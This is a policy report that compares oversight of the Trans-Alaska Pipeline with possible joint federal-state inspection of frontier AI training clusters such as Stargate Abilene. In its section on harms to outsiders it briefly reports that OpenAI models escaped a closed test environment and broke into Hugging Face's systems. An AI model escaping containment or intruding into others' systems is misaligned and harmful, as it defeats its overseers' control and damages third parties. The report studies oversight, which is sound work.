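# The Alaska Joint Pipeline Office as a Model for Joint Federal-State Inspection of Frontier AI Computing

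## The pipeline, the AI training cluster and the question

The Joint Pipeline Office (JPO) is a group of six federal and six Alaska state agencies that coordinate their oversight of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline System, a privately owned and operated oil pipeline. The agencies formed it in 1990. Each kept its own legal powers, but until 2004 they shared offices in Anchorage, inspected together and published joint reports. They still meet but do much less together.

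Like the pipeline, the computing clusters on which a few companies train the most capable AI models are large private installations that both the federal and state governments have reason to watch. Whether federal and state officials could inspect these clusters jointly, as in Alaska, depends first on how similar the clusters are to the pipeline.

### The pipeline and the events of 1989

The pipeline carries oil 800 miles from the Prudhoe Bay field, north of the Arctic Circle, to tankers at Valdez, a port on Prince William Sound. It opened in 1977. The pipe is 48 inches across and crosses three mountain ranges, about 800 rivers and streams, and three known seismic fault zones. More than half of it stands above ground on supports, because hot oil in a buried pipe would thaw the frozen soil that holds it up. Four pump stations now keep the oil moving, and the Valdez terminal has 14 storage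 tanks in service, according to *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

In 1988 the pipeline carried about 744 million barrels, a little over 2 million a day. Around that time it delivered nearly a quarter of U.S. crude oil production, according to GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (1991). By 2024 the annual total had dropped to 170 million barrels because the northern oil fields were producing less.

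Three oil companies own the system. Harvest Alaska, which bought BP's share in 2019, has 49.1 per cent, ConocoPhillips has 29.6 per cent and ExxonMobil has 21.3 per cent, according to Alyeska Pipeline Service Company's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026). They approve and pay for the budget of Alyeska, which operates the pipeline and the terminal for them with its own permanent staff. In 1991 the federal government administered the land along 579 miles of the route, and Alaska administered the other 221 miles, including the terminal.

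On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez, carrying oil from the pipeline, struck a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled over 11 million gallons, or about 260,000 barrels. The worst leak from the pipeline itself up to 1991 was 15,000 barrels, through a hole a saboteur had blown in it. The tanker spill changed the oversight of the pipeline, although even a thorough inspection of the pipe would not have prevented it.

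The other, quieter event of that year was a sharp rise in suspected corrosion on the pipeline. Alyeska checks for corrosion with "smart pigs", measuring devices that travel along the inside of the pipe. In 1987 it knew of 14 places where the outside of the pipe might be corroding, and by October 1989 it knew of 827. Much of the increase came from improved pigs and a change in how Alyeska interpreted their data. But when crews investigated 562 of the places, they confirmed corrosion at 65 per cent of them, and Alyeska began replacing 8.5 miles of pipe under the floodplain of the Atigun River.

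Alyeska made this discovery itself. Five federal and state agencies had the main oversight duties, and GAO found in 1991 that they had "relied on Alyeska to police itself". None of them had independently examined the corrosion systems before the company reported the problem. The regulators set up the joint office in January 1990, soon after the spill and the discovery of the corrosion. GAO's 2025 audit traces the office to the spill alone, but the corrosion is the better precedent for AI because the defect was inside privately owned equipment, only the operator's instruments could find it, and the authorities learned of it from the operator.

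### What a training cluster is

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, in one or more data centres, that a company uses together to train a model. The model consists of weights, an enormous set of numbers that start out more or less random. During a training run, the chips pass examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months. One chip alone would take far too long, so the chips divide the work and exchange results at every step. The network is therefore as necessary as the chips, since one slow link can delay the rest.

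The other parts look more like heavy industry. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a site needs substations, sometimes its own power plant, a cooling system, and a building designed around this equipment. The cluster periodically saves the weights to storage, and the final saved copy is the product. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

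One AI cluster in 2026 is at Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a programme of data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The campus has eight buildings. Crusoe (2025), which built them, announced plans for each to run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a single network. According to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated on 1 November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, the whole site has the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick. Epoch puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion and the power for the computing equipment at 824 megawatts.

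Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that cooling, lighting and other uses bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts. The electricity comes partly from the grid and partly from gas turbines on the site. One gigawatt would meet the demand of nearly a million homes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). The cloud company Oracle confirmed in September that six of the eight buildings were ready. The newest figures involve some guesswork because Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two have become ready since then.

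OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. This was almost certainly Abilene again, because no other Texas site had working capacity that spring. At 50,000 chips to a building, the run would have spread over at least three buildings.

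### Who owns the parts

Several companies stand behind that one cluster, each with a different piece of it.

- The landowner is Lancium, an energy infrastructure company. It built the campus's first substation, began a second and larger one, and leases ground to Crusoe, as the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) described. Lancium has owners of its own: funds of the investment firm Blackstone back it, and Nvidia has bought a stake, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026).
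- The data centre owner is a joint venture of Crusoe, funds that the asset manager Blue Owl runs, and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. The bank JPMorgan lent it $7.1 billion for the last six buildings, as reported in Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*.
- The cloud provider is Oracle. It rents the buildings and owns the chips. OpenAI has also said that Oracle is in charge of operating the supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*.
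- The frontier developer, meaning the company that builds the AI model, is OpenAI. It decides what to train and controls the weights that come out.

The pipeline has three owners too, but a single operator, Alyeska, answers for the whole system. Abilene has no equivalent, so an official with questions about the power supply would start with Lancium or Crusoe, but would go to Oracle to count the chips and would need OpenAI to learn what the chips were computing.

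The layers differ from cluster to cluster. At two of the other six Stargate sites, the Japanese investor SoftBank is to own the hardware instead of Oracle. Google trains its models in its own data centres and fills most of these roles itself.

### Permitting, inspection and enforcement

Permitting means giving permission in advance, and Alyeska is going through it now. The pipeline's right to cross public land runs for 30 years at a time, and the federal Bureau of Land Management opened its review of a renewal in August 2026, as it announced in *BLM Prepares to Permit Next Chapter of Trans Alaska Pipeline System* (2026). The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Notice of Application for Renewal of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline System* (2026) reports that the state received a matching application on 2 September; the current state lease expires in May 2034. The Abilene cluster has needed permits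 as well. Epoch AI's sources include an application for an air permit for the first two buildings, but an air permit covers emissions and sets no conditions on what the chips compute.

Inspection means checking what an operator actually does. The federal pipeline safety agency inspects the entire pipeline at least every three years, and makes further visits according to risk. Outsiders already do a modest version of this for Abilene: Epoch's analysts study satellite and drone images, look for chillers on the roofs and estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment. They can usually tell a working building from an unfinished one. They cannot see which model is in training, or whether any is. For that an inspector would have to go inside, or at least get records from inside, and might compare the training run that OpenAI had declared with the logs of Oracle's machines. (That example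 is hypothetical.)

Enforcement means compelling a correction or punishing a breach, and it can fail even where inspection has worked. During the pipeline's construction, the US Interior Department found hundreds of instances of damaged or badly fitted protective coating and issued formal reports on them. It then let the builders bury those sections unrepaired because Alyeska assured it that the company's other safeguards would prevent corrosion or catch it early. GAO found that 96 of the recorded faults were in the construction section where the worst corrosion later appeared.

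At an AI cluster, the simplest enforcement action would be an order to suspend a training run until the developer had corrected a safety fault. It is not obvious who at Abilene should receive such an order. OpenAI could halt the run, Oracle could switch off its chips, and the owner of the buildings could presumably cut the power, but the last two actions might also stop work unrelated to the fault.

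### What is alike and what is not

Private companies own both installations, and few companies are involved. One operator runs the whole pipeline. All seven Stargate sites are to serve OpenAI, and Axios named Anthropic, Meta and Google as the others that updated a leading model in the week of Astra's release. The full list of frontier developers is longer, but still short enough for a small inspectorate to know every firm on it.

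In both cases, a failure can also hurt people who have no part in the business. The Exxon Valdez spill harmed fishing, Alaska Native and tourism communities around Prince William Sound. In July 2026, news came out that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since placed Astra in the "critical" category for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, which means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

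The first difference is where harm can happen. A pipeline leaks somewhere along its route, and regulators can study each river crossing and unstable slope in advance. Oil can travel further once it is loaded onto a tanker, as happened in the 1989 tanker spill, but each barrel is in one place and can spill only once. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other data centres, and each copy works as well as the first. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI trained Astra in Texas and planned to offer it through its own services and Amazon's cloud. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model somewhere else again. The break-in at Hugging Face did its damage on another company's computers, regardless of where the models were running.

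The cluster is still worth inspecting. During training the model exists in few places, and nobody can hide or quickly move eight buildings and a gigawatt of power supply. But while a pipeline inspector works roughly where the oil would spill, an inspector at Abilene would be where the hazard begins and would have little control over it after the weights had left.

The pipeline and the Abilene campus also differ in less obvious ways. The pipeline crosses largely public land with the government's permission, whereas Lancium owns the Abilene campus. The pipeline has followed the same route for almost fifty years, while Abilene went from cleared ground to eight buildings in about two and a half. Alyeska is responsible for the whole pipeline system, but no single company is responsible for everything at Abilene. Which parts of the joint office depend on features of the pipeline that AI clusters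 lack?

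## What a joint office is: shared work with separate legal powers

The Joint Pipeline Office (JPO) is a set of written agreements to share staff, information and premises among agencies that already had powers over the same operator. Joining did not change those powers. Almost nothing about this legal form is specific to pipelines, so federal and state agencies could sign similar agreements for an AI training cluster. But the agreements would achieve little unless the agencies already had some authority over the cluster.

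The Joint Pipeline Office described its members on its old website as "sharing similar regulatory or management responsibilities". Their staff worked together on permits, corrosion and oil spills, but any agency with jurisdiction over a problem could take the lead or act independently. The office could therefore publish a report in its own name, but an order to Alyeska had to come from a member agency under that agency's own law.

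### The founding in 1990

The federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) and Alaska's Department of Natural Resources, which administer the pipeline's route across federal and state land, started the office with a memorandum of understanding. Sources disagree on the date. GAO put the founding in January 1990, and the JPO's later agreements put it in March. The Interior Department, BLM's parent, told GAO that the agencies had signed in May, and Alaska gave July as the official start. A statute would have set a start date. The JPO instead took in members gradually, and by April 1991 it had 38 full-time staff.

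In the Anchorage office, BLM and the state department shared services such as computer systems, the front desk and building security. A professional librarian collected the existing studies of the pipeline. The federal pipeline safety office monitored the line from Lakewood, Colorado, until June 1990, when it posted a full-time inspector to Anchorage, where he could work alongside the other agencies' staff.

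Participation was mandatory for the state agencies and voluntary for the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) participated only part-time at first, which GAO thought might weaken oversight of the Valdez terminal. GAO found that by 1994, 11 of the 12 agencies had signed an agreement to support the office. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service declined because it could not make a significant new commitment of time and resources, and nobody in the office could make it sign. It had kept a full-time employee there in 1991, so an agency could evidently work in the JPO without signing.

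### The structure of 2008

In 2008 the agencies set out a formal structure in two agreements. An Executive Council of six state commissioners and seven senior federal officials was at the top, co-chaired by BLM's Alaska director and the state's commissioner of natural resources. It met when the co-chairs or a majority of members wanted to. Below it, a Management Team of agency representatives ran the joint work. Standing teams handled permanent subjects and ad hoc teams handled particular problems.

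The Joint Pipeline Office's Executive Council agreement, from June 2008, also promised pipeline operators a single point of contact. It made BLM and the Department of Natural Resources the lead agencies only "administratively", meaning they would run the office but have no right to direct the other members. Any agency could leave at any time by writing to the co-chairs.

Officials from all eight agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2025 audit said that the JPO no longer used this structure, and officials from four said it no longer had an Executive Council.

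### The draft of May 2026, clause by clause

The Bureau of Land Management's *Memorandum of Agreement Establishing an Operating Agreement for the Joint Pipeline Office* (draft of 14 May 2026) would replace the 2008 operating agreement. It names eight federal bodies and six state departments as parties. Most of its legal substance is in a few short clauses.

The agreement does not affect "the statutory responsibility or authority of any agency" or oblige an agency to spend money that its legislature has not approved. For example, BLM could not use the agreement to enforce clean air law or to stop EPA from enforcing it.

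A joint office also leaves gaps in the law unfilled, because meeting regularly gives agencies no new powers. In August 2023 a fire broke out during the cleaning of a tank at the Valdez terminal. A citizens' council that monitors the terminal under a 1990 federal law asked the JPO who oversaw such work. Three of the JPO's twelve agencies replied in a joint letter that no single member had authority over every aspect of it, GAO reported.

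**Consensus.** The Management Team is to "make an effort to reach decisions through consensus", which means that the agencies with jurisdiction agree or do not object. Silence therefore counts as consent, and an agency without jurisdiction cannot block a decision. The team decides on priorities, shared resources and the creation of teams, but not on whether a member should enforce its own law.

Any agency may leave the agreement by giving the Management Team 60 days' written notice, and it need not give a reason. The agreement can be amended only if all participating agencies concur in writing.

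When agencies with jurisdiction disagree, they are to consult each other and use any dispute procedures they already have. If they still cannot agree, each may still act under its own authority.

The agencies agree to share information about construction, maintenance and operations, but each keeps its own case files. They also agree to protect properly marked documents as far as their own federal or state laws permit. This clause would probably matter most to an AI company, since a confidential document passed from a federal to a state agency could become subject to a second set of disclosure rules.

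Much of the rest of the agreement is optional. The agencies "may agree to coordinate their oversight efforts", and each "may" write an annual work plan. Only the signatories can enforce the agreement, so neither Alyeska nor a member of the public could sue to make the agencies do either.

No one appears to have signed the memorandum yet. The signature lines in the May draft are blank, and one is for the Minerals Management Service, which no longer exists. The Bureau of Land Management's April draft listed five standing teams, on subjects such as corrosion and emergency preparedness. A reviewer objected that "we do not have any standing teams", and the May draft lists all five as examples of ad hoc teams instead. The May draft still requires the Management Team to schedule Executive Council meetings, although nothing else in it provides for a council.

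In September 2026 the Bureau of Land Management's *Joint Pipeline Office* web page still described the agreement as being coordinated between the agencies. An earlier update, drafted in 2023, was also unsigned in February 2025. The agencies have therefore spent about three years drafting an agreement that would not change any agency's powers. The delay has not stopped any inspections, because inspectors work under their agencies' own laws and the JPO's members still meet about once a month. But it has left the division of work vague, and officials from three of the eight agencies told GAO in 2025 that they found the roles unclear.

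### If one agency wants a shutdown

Suppose that engineers find a weakened section of pipe on state land. Alaska's Department of Natural Resources wants Alyeska to stop the oil, while the federal pipeline safety agency thinks that a lower pressure would be safe enough. (The case is invented, and it assumes that the state's right-of-way agreement allows such an order.)

Under the May draft, the Management Team would fail to reach a consensus because an agency with jurisdiction objects. It would then pass the question to the members with jurisdiction, who would consult. If they still disagreed, the state could order the shutdown on its own. The federal safety agency would have no veto, and BLM could not settle the disagreement.

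The result is different if the agency that wants the shutdown has no power to order one. It can only try to persuade an agency that does, and the oil keeps flowing unless it succeeds. Overlapping powers to stop an operation therefore favour the most cautious of the agencies that hold them, while a shutdown that only one agency can order depends on persuading that agency.

The draft sets no time limit for the consultation. It is also unclear whether the state must finish consulting before it acts in an emergency, although another clause preserves each agency's ability to "review and respond to issues", which suggests that the state need not. The draft has no rule for contradictory orders either. If the federal agency approved a restart while the state's order was still in force, Alyeska would presumably not restart, and a court might have to decide whether federal law overrode the state's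 order.

A decision from the office's first year followed the same pattern without an open quarrel. In December 1990 Alyeska wanted to raise the operating pressure near Atigun Pass, where the corrosion was worst. The federal pipeline safety office discussed the request with its partners in the JPO, evaluated the wall-thickness measurements itself, and refused the request under its own authority.

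### The Office of the Federal Inspector

The alternative is to give the powers to one office, so that one official can decide. The federal government had already tried this for another pipeline, meant to carry natural gas from Prudhoe Bay through Canada to California and the Midwest. Congress and the president wanted to avoid the overlapping federal regulation, delays and cost overruns that had troubled construction of the oil pipeline.

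A 1979 presidential reorganisation plan created the Office of the Federal Inspector and transferred to it certain powers from nine departments and agencies, among them Interior, Transportation, EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers. The president appointed the inspector, subject to Senate confirmation. The inspector coordinated the federal permits for the gas pipeline, enforced their conditions and oversaw construction. The law required the office to close one year after the pipeline was complete.

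Bayer (1992), the last inspector, wrote in *Report to the President on the Construction of the Alaska Natural Gas* that the office had performed well during construction. With a staff of nearly 150, it oversaw the 1,512-mile first phase, which the companies finished in 1982, on time and under budget. Bayer was judging his own office, but he had little reason to flatter it because he was recommending its abolition.

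The finished sections carried Canadian gas. The Alaskan section was never built, because new discoveries made gas plentiful and the companies postponed the work in April 1982. The inspector's office closed its field offices and continued for another decade, though it had little left to inspect. When two of the companies later wanted to extend their finished sections, they applied under ordinary pipeline law instead of going through the inspector. Bayer advised returning the office's powers to the agencies they had come from, but when Congress abolished the office in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, it gave those powers to the Secretary of Energy.

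This experiment failed because of the gas market, so it is weak evidence against concentrating powers in one office. It is better evidence against tying a regulator to a single project that may never be built. The inspector held only federal powers and Alaska kept its own, so even this office would have had to work out an arrangement with the state.

The people who set up the JPO knew this history. In an interview for *Joint Pipeline Office ties up six renewals, one new ROW permit* (Nelson 2002), Jerry Brossia, an early state pipeline coordinator who later became BLM's senior official at the JPO, recalled a late-1970s conference on the lessons of the oil pipeline, where participants concluded that a single agency should be in charge. President Carter took up the idea for the gas pipeline, but it went no further once that project stalled.

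Brossia and a BLM colleague, John Santora, then tried a smaller reform for placer miners, who wash gold out of gravel. They found that ten or twelve agencies were asking the miners the same questions on different forms. They replaced these with one application form, one place to submit it and a shared inspection programme. Their principle was "to always use existing law", because trying to change the law would conflict with some agency's settled policies and with politics. Santora was BLM's contact for setting up the JPO in 1990. The new office shared the single agency's aim of one coordinated process, but it followed the placer mining reform in working within existing law.

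### Who is in charge?

The agencies could start quickly because each kept its own powers. They needed no new statute, and none had to fight to keep its authority. A single office with both federal and state powers would probably have required action by Congress and Alaska's legislature. The joint office was at work within about a year of the Exxon Valdez spill. Alaska told GAO in April 1991 that the office had already reviewed the pipeline's oil spill plan in detail and required 762 improvements, at an estimated cost of $50 million.

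GAO welcomed the new office in its 1991 audit but objected that it had no clear leader. Without one, GAO said, nobody could ensure that every agency recorded its inspections, punished violations and checked that Alyeska had corrected them. The agencies might also have disagreements that nobody could resolve, which could make the office short-lived.

The oil storage tanks at Valdez illustrate the worry. EPA and the federal Transportation Department both had jurisdiction over the soundness of the 18 tanks, but EPA had never inspected them. A task force had recently decided that EPA would write the rules for overseeing the tanks, but Alaska's comments on the audit showed that the state expected the Transportation Department to monitor them.

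The agencies disagreed about GAO's view that the office needed central leadership. Transportation said the agencies had "no authority over each other" and saw no need for a statute naming a lead agency, since shared leadership was working. Alaska rejected any supervision of the office from Washington. Interior would accept a commission as the lead body only if the joint office failed. EPA agreed with GAO that someone had to lead but said it would not take that role. GAO replied that it had not asked for a statute naming a lead agency, but still thought central leadership would help.

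BLM claimed the role two years later, when its director testified at House subcommittee hearings on the pipeline's safety in July 1993. He said the bureau would use its authority as the JPO's lead agency to oversee the pipeline thoroughly. BLM commissioned an outside audit of Alyeska the next month, and the JPO later added staff and reorganised its monitoring.

BLM could do all this with its own broad powers and budget, but it did not gain authority over the other agencies. GAO reported in 1995 that EPA, the federal pipeline safety office and Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation together had 28 people at the JPO, and that each had kept final responsibility for its own regulation.

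The JPO has lasted 36 years, despite GAO's fear that it would be short-lived. Officials attribute its decline after 2004 to fewer projects and changes in federal roles, not to disputes. In 2025, officials from all eight agencies that GAO interviewed still named BLM and the Department of Natural Resources as the leaders. But when GAO recommended that the JPO clarify its members' roles, it addressed the recommendation only to BLM, to carry out "in collaboration with" the others. BLM cannot order the other members to agree. According to GAO, BLM was still reviewing the list of roles with them in July 2026.

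## Who permits, inspects and enforces on the Trans-Alaska Pipeline

No single agency oversees every part of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Eight of the JPO's twelve agencies do most of the safety work, and each has its own legal basis and means of making Alyeska comply. Which agency is responsible for a task depends on who owns the land, which subject a law covers, and whether a federal agency has handed the work to the state. Often several agencies are responsible for the same task, and occasionally no agency is.

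The table below gives the main powers. The legal bases are mostly those GAO listed in 2025. Many of the duties come from GAO's 1991 and 1995 descriptions, and some details may have changed since. PHMSA is the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which took over the Transportation Department's Office of Pipeline Safety in 2004. A dash means GAO described no such role.

| Agency | Legal basis | Permits | Inspects | Can compel |
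|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (BLM) | Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act of 1973; Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 | Use of federal land; construction and repairs | Construction, operation and maintenance on federal land | Changes needed for safety; a temporary halt |
| PHMSA | Federal pipeline safety law | – | Safety of the entire pipeline | Compliance with federal safety standards; adequate repairs after an accident |
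| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Clean Water Act; Clean Air Act | Wastewater discharges at Valdez (in 1991) | Spill prevention at storage tanks; the state's enforcement of air rules | Compliance with federal air and water law |
| Coast Guard | Federal port safety law; Clean Water Act | Bridges over navigable waters | Transfers of oil to tankers; security at the terminal | Compliance with its transfer and security rules |
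| Alaska Department of Natural Resources | Alaska's Right-of-Way Leasing Act | Use of state land | Operations on state land and at Valdez | Improvements; a halt to unsafe operations |
| Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation | State oil pollution law; parts of the Clean Air Act | Air emissions; oil spill plans | Emissions, spill drills and clean-ups | Changes to a spill plan before approval |
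| Alaska Department of Labor | State worker safety law | – | Worker safety; building codes | Compliance with both |
| Alaska Department of Fish and Game | State fish and game law | Work that affects fish and wildlife | Effects on fish and game on state land | Compliance with its permits |

The JPO's other members have narrower roles. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for work in wetlands and navigable waters, and Alaska's transportation department issues them for construction along its highways.

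### Division by land

A right-of-way agreement is a contract between a government and the pipeline's owners, so who enforces it depends largely on which land the pipe crosses. BLM enforces agreements on federal land, and Alaska's Department of Natural Resources, with similar powers, enforces them on state land and some private land. The boundary between their jurisdictions has moved a long way since 1991.

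| Year | Federal miles | State miles | Joint miles | Private miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 579 | 221, including private land | – | – |
| 1995 | 401 | 353 | 26 | 20 |
| 2003 | 427 | 344 | – | 29 |
| 2026 | – | 580 | – | – |

The 1991 and 1995 figures are from GAO. The Department of the Interior gave the 2003 figures when it renewed the federal agreement, and the 2026 figure is from the Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *TAPS Renewal Application & Public Hearings*.

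GAO did not explain why the federal share fell so sharply between 1991 and 1995, but land transfers probably account for most of the change. When Alaska became a state in 1959, it gained the right to about 105 million acres of federal land. In December 1971 the federal government reserved the pipeline corridor from Valdez to Toolik Lake, on the northern flank of the Brooks Range, which prevented the state from taking land there. It has since lifted parts of that reservation many times, partly to transfer land to the state and to Alaska Native corporations, according to the Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Frequently Asked Questions and Information related to the Revocation of PLO 5150*.

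Some of the change may come from how officials counted. The 1991 figures had no separate category for miles that both governments administer. The 2003 federal figure equals the 1995 federal and joint figures combined (401 + 26 = 427), so the apparent federal gain between those years was probably just a reclassification of the same land.

In May 2026 the federal government gave Alaska about 1.4 million acres north of the Yukon River, including parts of the pipeline corridor, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Transfers 1.4 Million Acres in Dalton Utility Corridor to State of Alaska* (2026). The land the government had opened for transfer lies along about 243 miles of the Dalton Highway, which the pipeline roughly follows. The state's share of the route has grown by 236 miles since 2003, so this transfer could account for nearly all of the growth. Alaska now owns the land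 under almost exactly as many miles of the pipeline as the federal government administered in 1991.

The change may not be final, because a group led by the Northern Alaska Environmental Center sued in March 2026 to overturn the order that opened the land.

When federal land passes to Alaska, the state takes over enforcement, but the federal agreement may still apply. The original 1974 federal agreement, included in the Department of the Interior's *Renewal of the Agreement and Grant of Right-of-Way for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2003), covered some land that Alaska was already due to receive. The federal right-of-way there would end once the state had a valid claim to the land and a valid state lease existed. On other land, the federal agreement can remain in force after the transfer. GAO reported in 1995 that Alaska was enforcing the federal agreement on certain state-owned land, and the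 Alaska Department of Natural Resources expected to do the same along the stretch it was about to receive in 2026.

A state official may now be holding Alyeska to a contract its owners signed with the federal government. Each transfer shrinks BLM's role as the landowner's representative, although the same department said the transfer would "not change oversight" of the pipeline. Its statement is true of PHMSA and EPA, whose powers do not depend on who owns the land.

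### Division by subject

Most of the other agencies have authority over a particular subject, regardless of location. PHMSA applies the same standards for design, testing, operation and maintenance on federal, state and private land. The Labor Department is responsible for worker safety throughout the system.

A single piece of equipment can fall under several sets of rules. At a storage tank in Valdez, for example, the state environmental department regulates the vapours that escape, EPA's rules require a containment area around the tank in case oil leaks, and pipeline safety law covers the strength of the steel. The Coast Guard regulates the transfer of oil from the terminal to a tanker.

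The right-of-way agreements are so broad that they overlap with nearly all of this. They make Alyeska responsible for meeting air quality rules, preventing erosion and letting fish and big game pass freely. On most questions, therefore, one agency has authority because it oversees the land and another because it regulates the subject.

The right-of-way agreements and federal safety rules do not always require the same thing. In 1991 both agreements required a leak detection system. The federal rules required only procedures for dealing with leaks, and the Transportation Department essentially held Alyeska to its own operating plan. The agreements, as contracts with one operator, could demand more than rules written for every pipeline in the country.

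Agencies used similar powers over Alyeska's oil spill plans differently. BLM and the Department of Natural Resources approved the plans for the pipeline every year, while the Department of Environmental Conservation was responsible for approving the Valdez terminal's plan. In November 1986 the environmental department ordered a demonstration because it doubted that the terminal could respond to a spill. Its inspector saw failings in how Alyeska's coordinator managed the response, so the department demanded changes to the 1987 plan. It gave no final approval that year, and the terminal operated under conditional approval until 1989.

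BLM was more lenient. When it approved the pipeline plans for 1985 and 1986, it suggested better aerial photographs, a plan for disposing of oily waste and a response team at one of the pump stations. Only the photographs had improved by the time BLM approved the 1987 plan. An agency can therefore use its power to approve plans as a means of enforcement only if it is willing to withhold approval. Even the stricter department let the terminal keep operating for two years while it waited.

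### Division by delegation

Delegation gives a state the everyday work of running a federal programme. For example, EPA can delegate a Clean Air Act programme to a state that adopts rules at least as strict as EPA's. The state then has the main responsibility for issuing permits, inspecting and enforcing. EPA monitors the state's work and may still enforce every requirement itself if the state fails to act adequately.

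Under this arrangement, Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation issues the air permits for the pipeline and the terminal. In 1991, EPA still ran the water pollution programme itself and issued the wastewater permit for Valdez, which the state helped draft.

Under delegation, the state and EPA both still have power over the same emissions, but the state acts first and EPA has a duty to notice if it does not. When two agencies have overlapping powers without this arrangement, each may not know whether the other is acting.

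Dividing authority by land, unlike dividing it by subject or delegation, requires a government to own or administer the land. Abilene's data centres stand on private land, so a similar division of work there would have to rely on subject and delegation, and a law would first have to make the training of AI models a regulated subject.

### Three agencies and one buried mile

Corrosion protection is a good example of overlap because both right-of-way agreements and the federal safety rules require it. Imagine a mile of buried pipe that starts on federal land and ends on state land. Alyeska protects the steel in three ways:

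- An epoxy coating, wrapped in tape, keeps water away from the metal.
- Metal ribbons in the soil, connected to the pipe, send an electric current onto it. If enough current reaches the steel, it does not corrode. Engineers call this cathodic protection.
- Smart pigs measure where the wall has become thinner.

The agencies' work on that mile would go roughly as follows.

1. Before the pipe goes into the ground, the federal and state governments review the design under their own agreements. Both approved Alyeska's corrosion system before the pipeline opened.
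2. Once oil is flowing, Alyeska takes the measurements and keeps the records. BLM can check them against the federal agreement and the Department of Natural Resources against the state one. PHMSA can check the whole mile against its safety rules.
3. If a pig finds a thin patch, Alyeska digs down to look at it. A repair on the federal half needs BLM's approval in advance, and the state has similar authority over its half. PHMSA has to consider whether the remaining steel is strong enough for the pressure of the oil, whichever half it is in.
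4. If Alyeska does too little, the land agency can require a change or halt an unsafe operation. PHMSA can enforce its own standards at the same time.

Three agencies therefore check the mile of pipe, two of them at any one point. On land that the federal and state governments administer jointly, all three might have authority over the same point.

During construction this overlap produced some useful advice. Interior had found the damaged coating, and nobody had used these corrosion systems on so large a pipeline or in such harsh Arctic conditions. The Transportation Department therefore recommended that Interior require regular surveys with pigs, which Interior could do under its contract even though pipeline operators did not normally have to make them.

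After that, however, three agencies were little better than one. All three knew the system had weaknesses, but they accepted Alyeska's data until 1989. If inspectors all rely on the operator's figures, a mistake in those figures can mislead them all.

In January 1990 the three agencies began monitoring the system together under a shared plan. The state reviewed old construction records and inspected sections of pipe for badly applied coating. The Transportation Department assessed the wall measurements itself before refusing Alyeska's request for higher pressure. The agencies' powers still overlapped, but they were now examining different evidence instead of accepting the same reports.

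### The storage tanks that no agency inspected

The 18 oil tanks at Valdez could hold about 9 million barrels, more than 30 times what the Exxon Valdez spilled. Several agencies could have checked whether the tanks were sound, but before 1989 none did. According to GAO, part of the reason was that they were unsure who had jurisdiction. Each had some explanation for leaving the tanks alone:

- EPA had authority under the Clean Water Act, and a 1971 memorandum with the Transportation Department gave it responsibility for the tanks. Its officials said that the existing rules were open to interpretation and that operators had not always met them.
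- The Transportation Department had authority under pipeline safety law, but the memorandum had assigned the work to EPA.
- Alaska's Department of Natural Resources enforced the right-of-way agreement that covered the terminal. Its officials said they relied on other federal and state agencies to monitor operations there.
- BLM did not think it had direct authority over the tanks. GAO disagreed, at least in part: a failure at the terminal would affect the pipeline on federal land, and BLM had a right of access, so it could and should have stepped in when nobody else did.

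A 1982 U.S. Geological Survey report had publicly warned that groundwater damaged the asphalt liner beneath the tanks during construction, leaving a space where moisture could collect. Alyeska then inspected three tanks and reported little or no corrosion. In 1989, using more sensitive instruments, it found pits over about 1 per cent of the surface in two tanks. The pits went halfway through the quarter-inch steel floor.

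By October 1990 Alyeska had found corrosion in three more tanks. Two needed repairs, one of them over an area of 83 square feet. The company planned to inspect all 18 tanks by 1995, and the state began to monitor its repairs.

The 1971 memorandum, the most instructive part of the case, was supposed to prevent overlap by making one agency, EPA, responsible. It may have made matters worse, because it gave the Transportation Department a reason to stay away while EPA did nothing. An agreement about who will inspect is of little use unless someone later checks that the inspection took place.

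The JPO gives the agencies a regular opportunity to ask each other questions. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation has a staff member for this purpose, whose job includes coordinating with other agencies where their authority overlaps, according to its *DEC Liaison to the State Pipeline Coordinator's Office & Joint Pipeline Office*.

The law has also become clearer since then. In the late 1990s the Transportation Department adopted new safety standards for certain crude oil tanks. GAO reported in 2025 that BLM, PHMSA, EPA, the Coast Guard and the state environmental department each oversee some aspect of the tanks at Valdez. Even so, vapour leaks were found in 2022 on 12 of the 14 tanks still in service. GAO did not say whether better oversight would have prevented the leaks, so they do not prove that the agencies had again left the work to each other.

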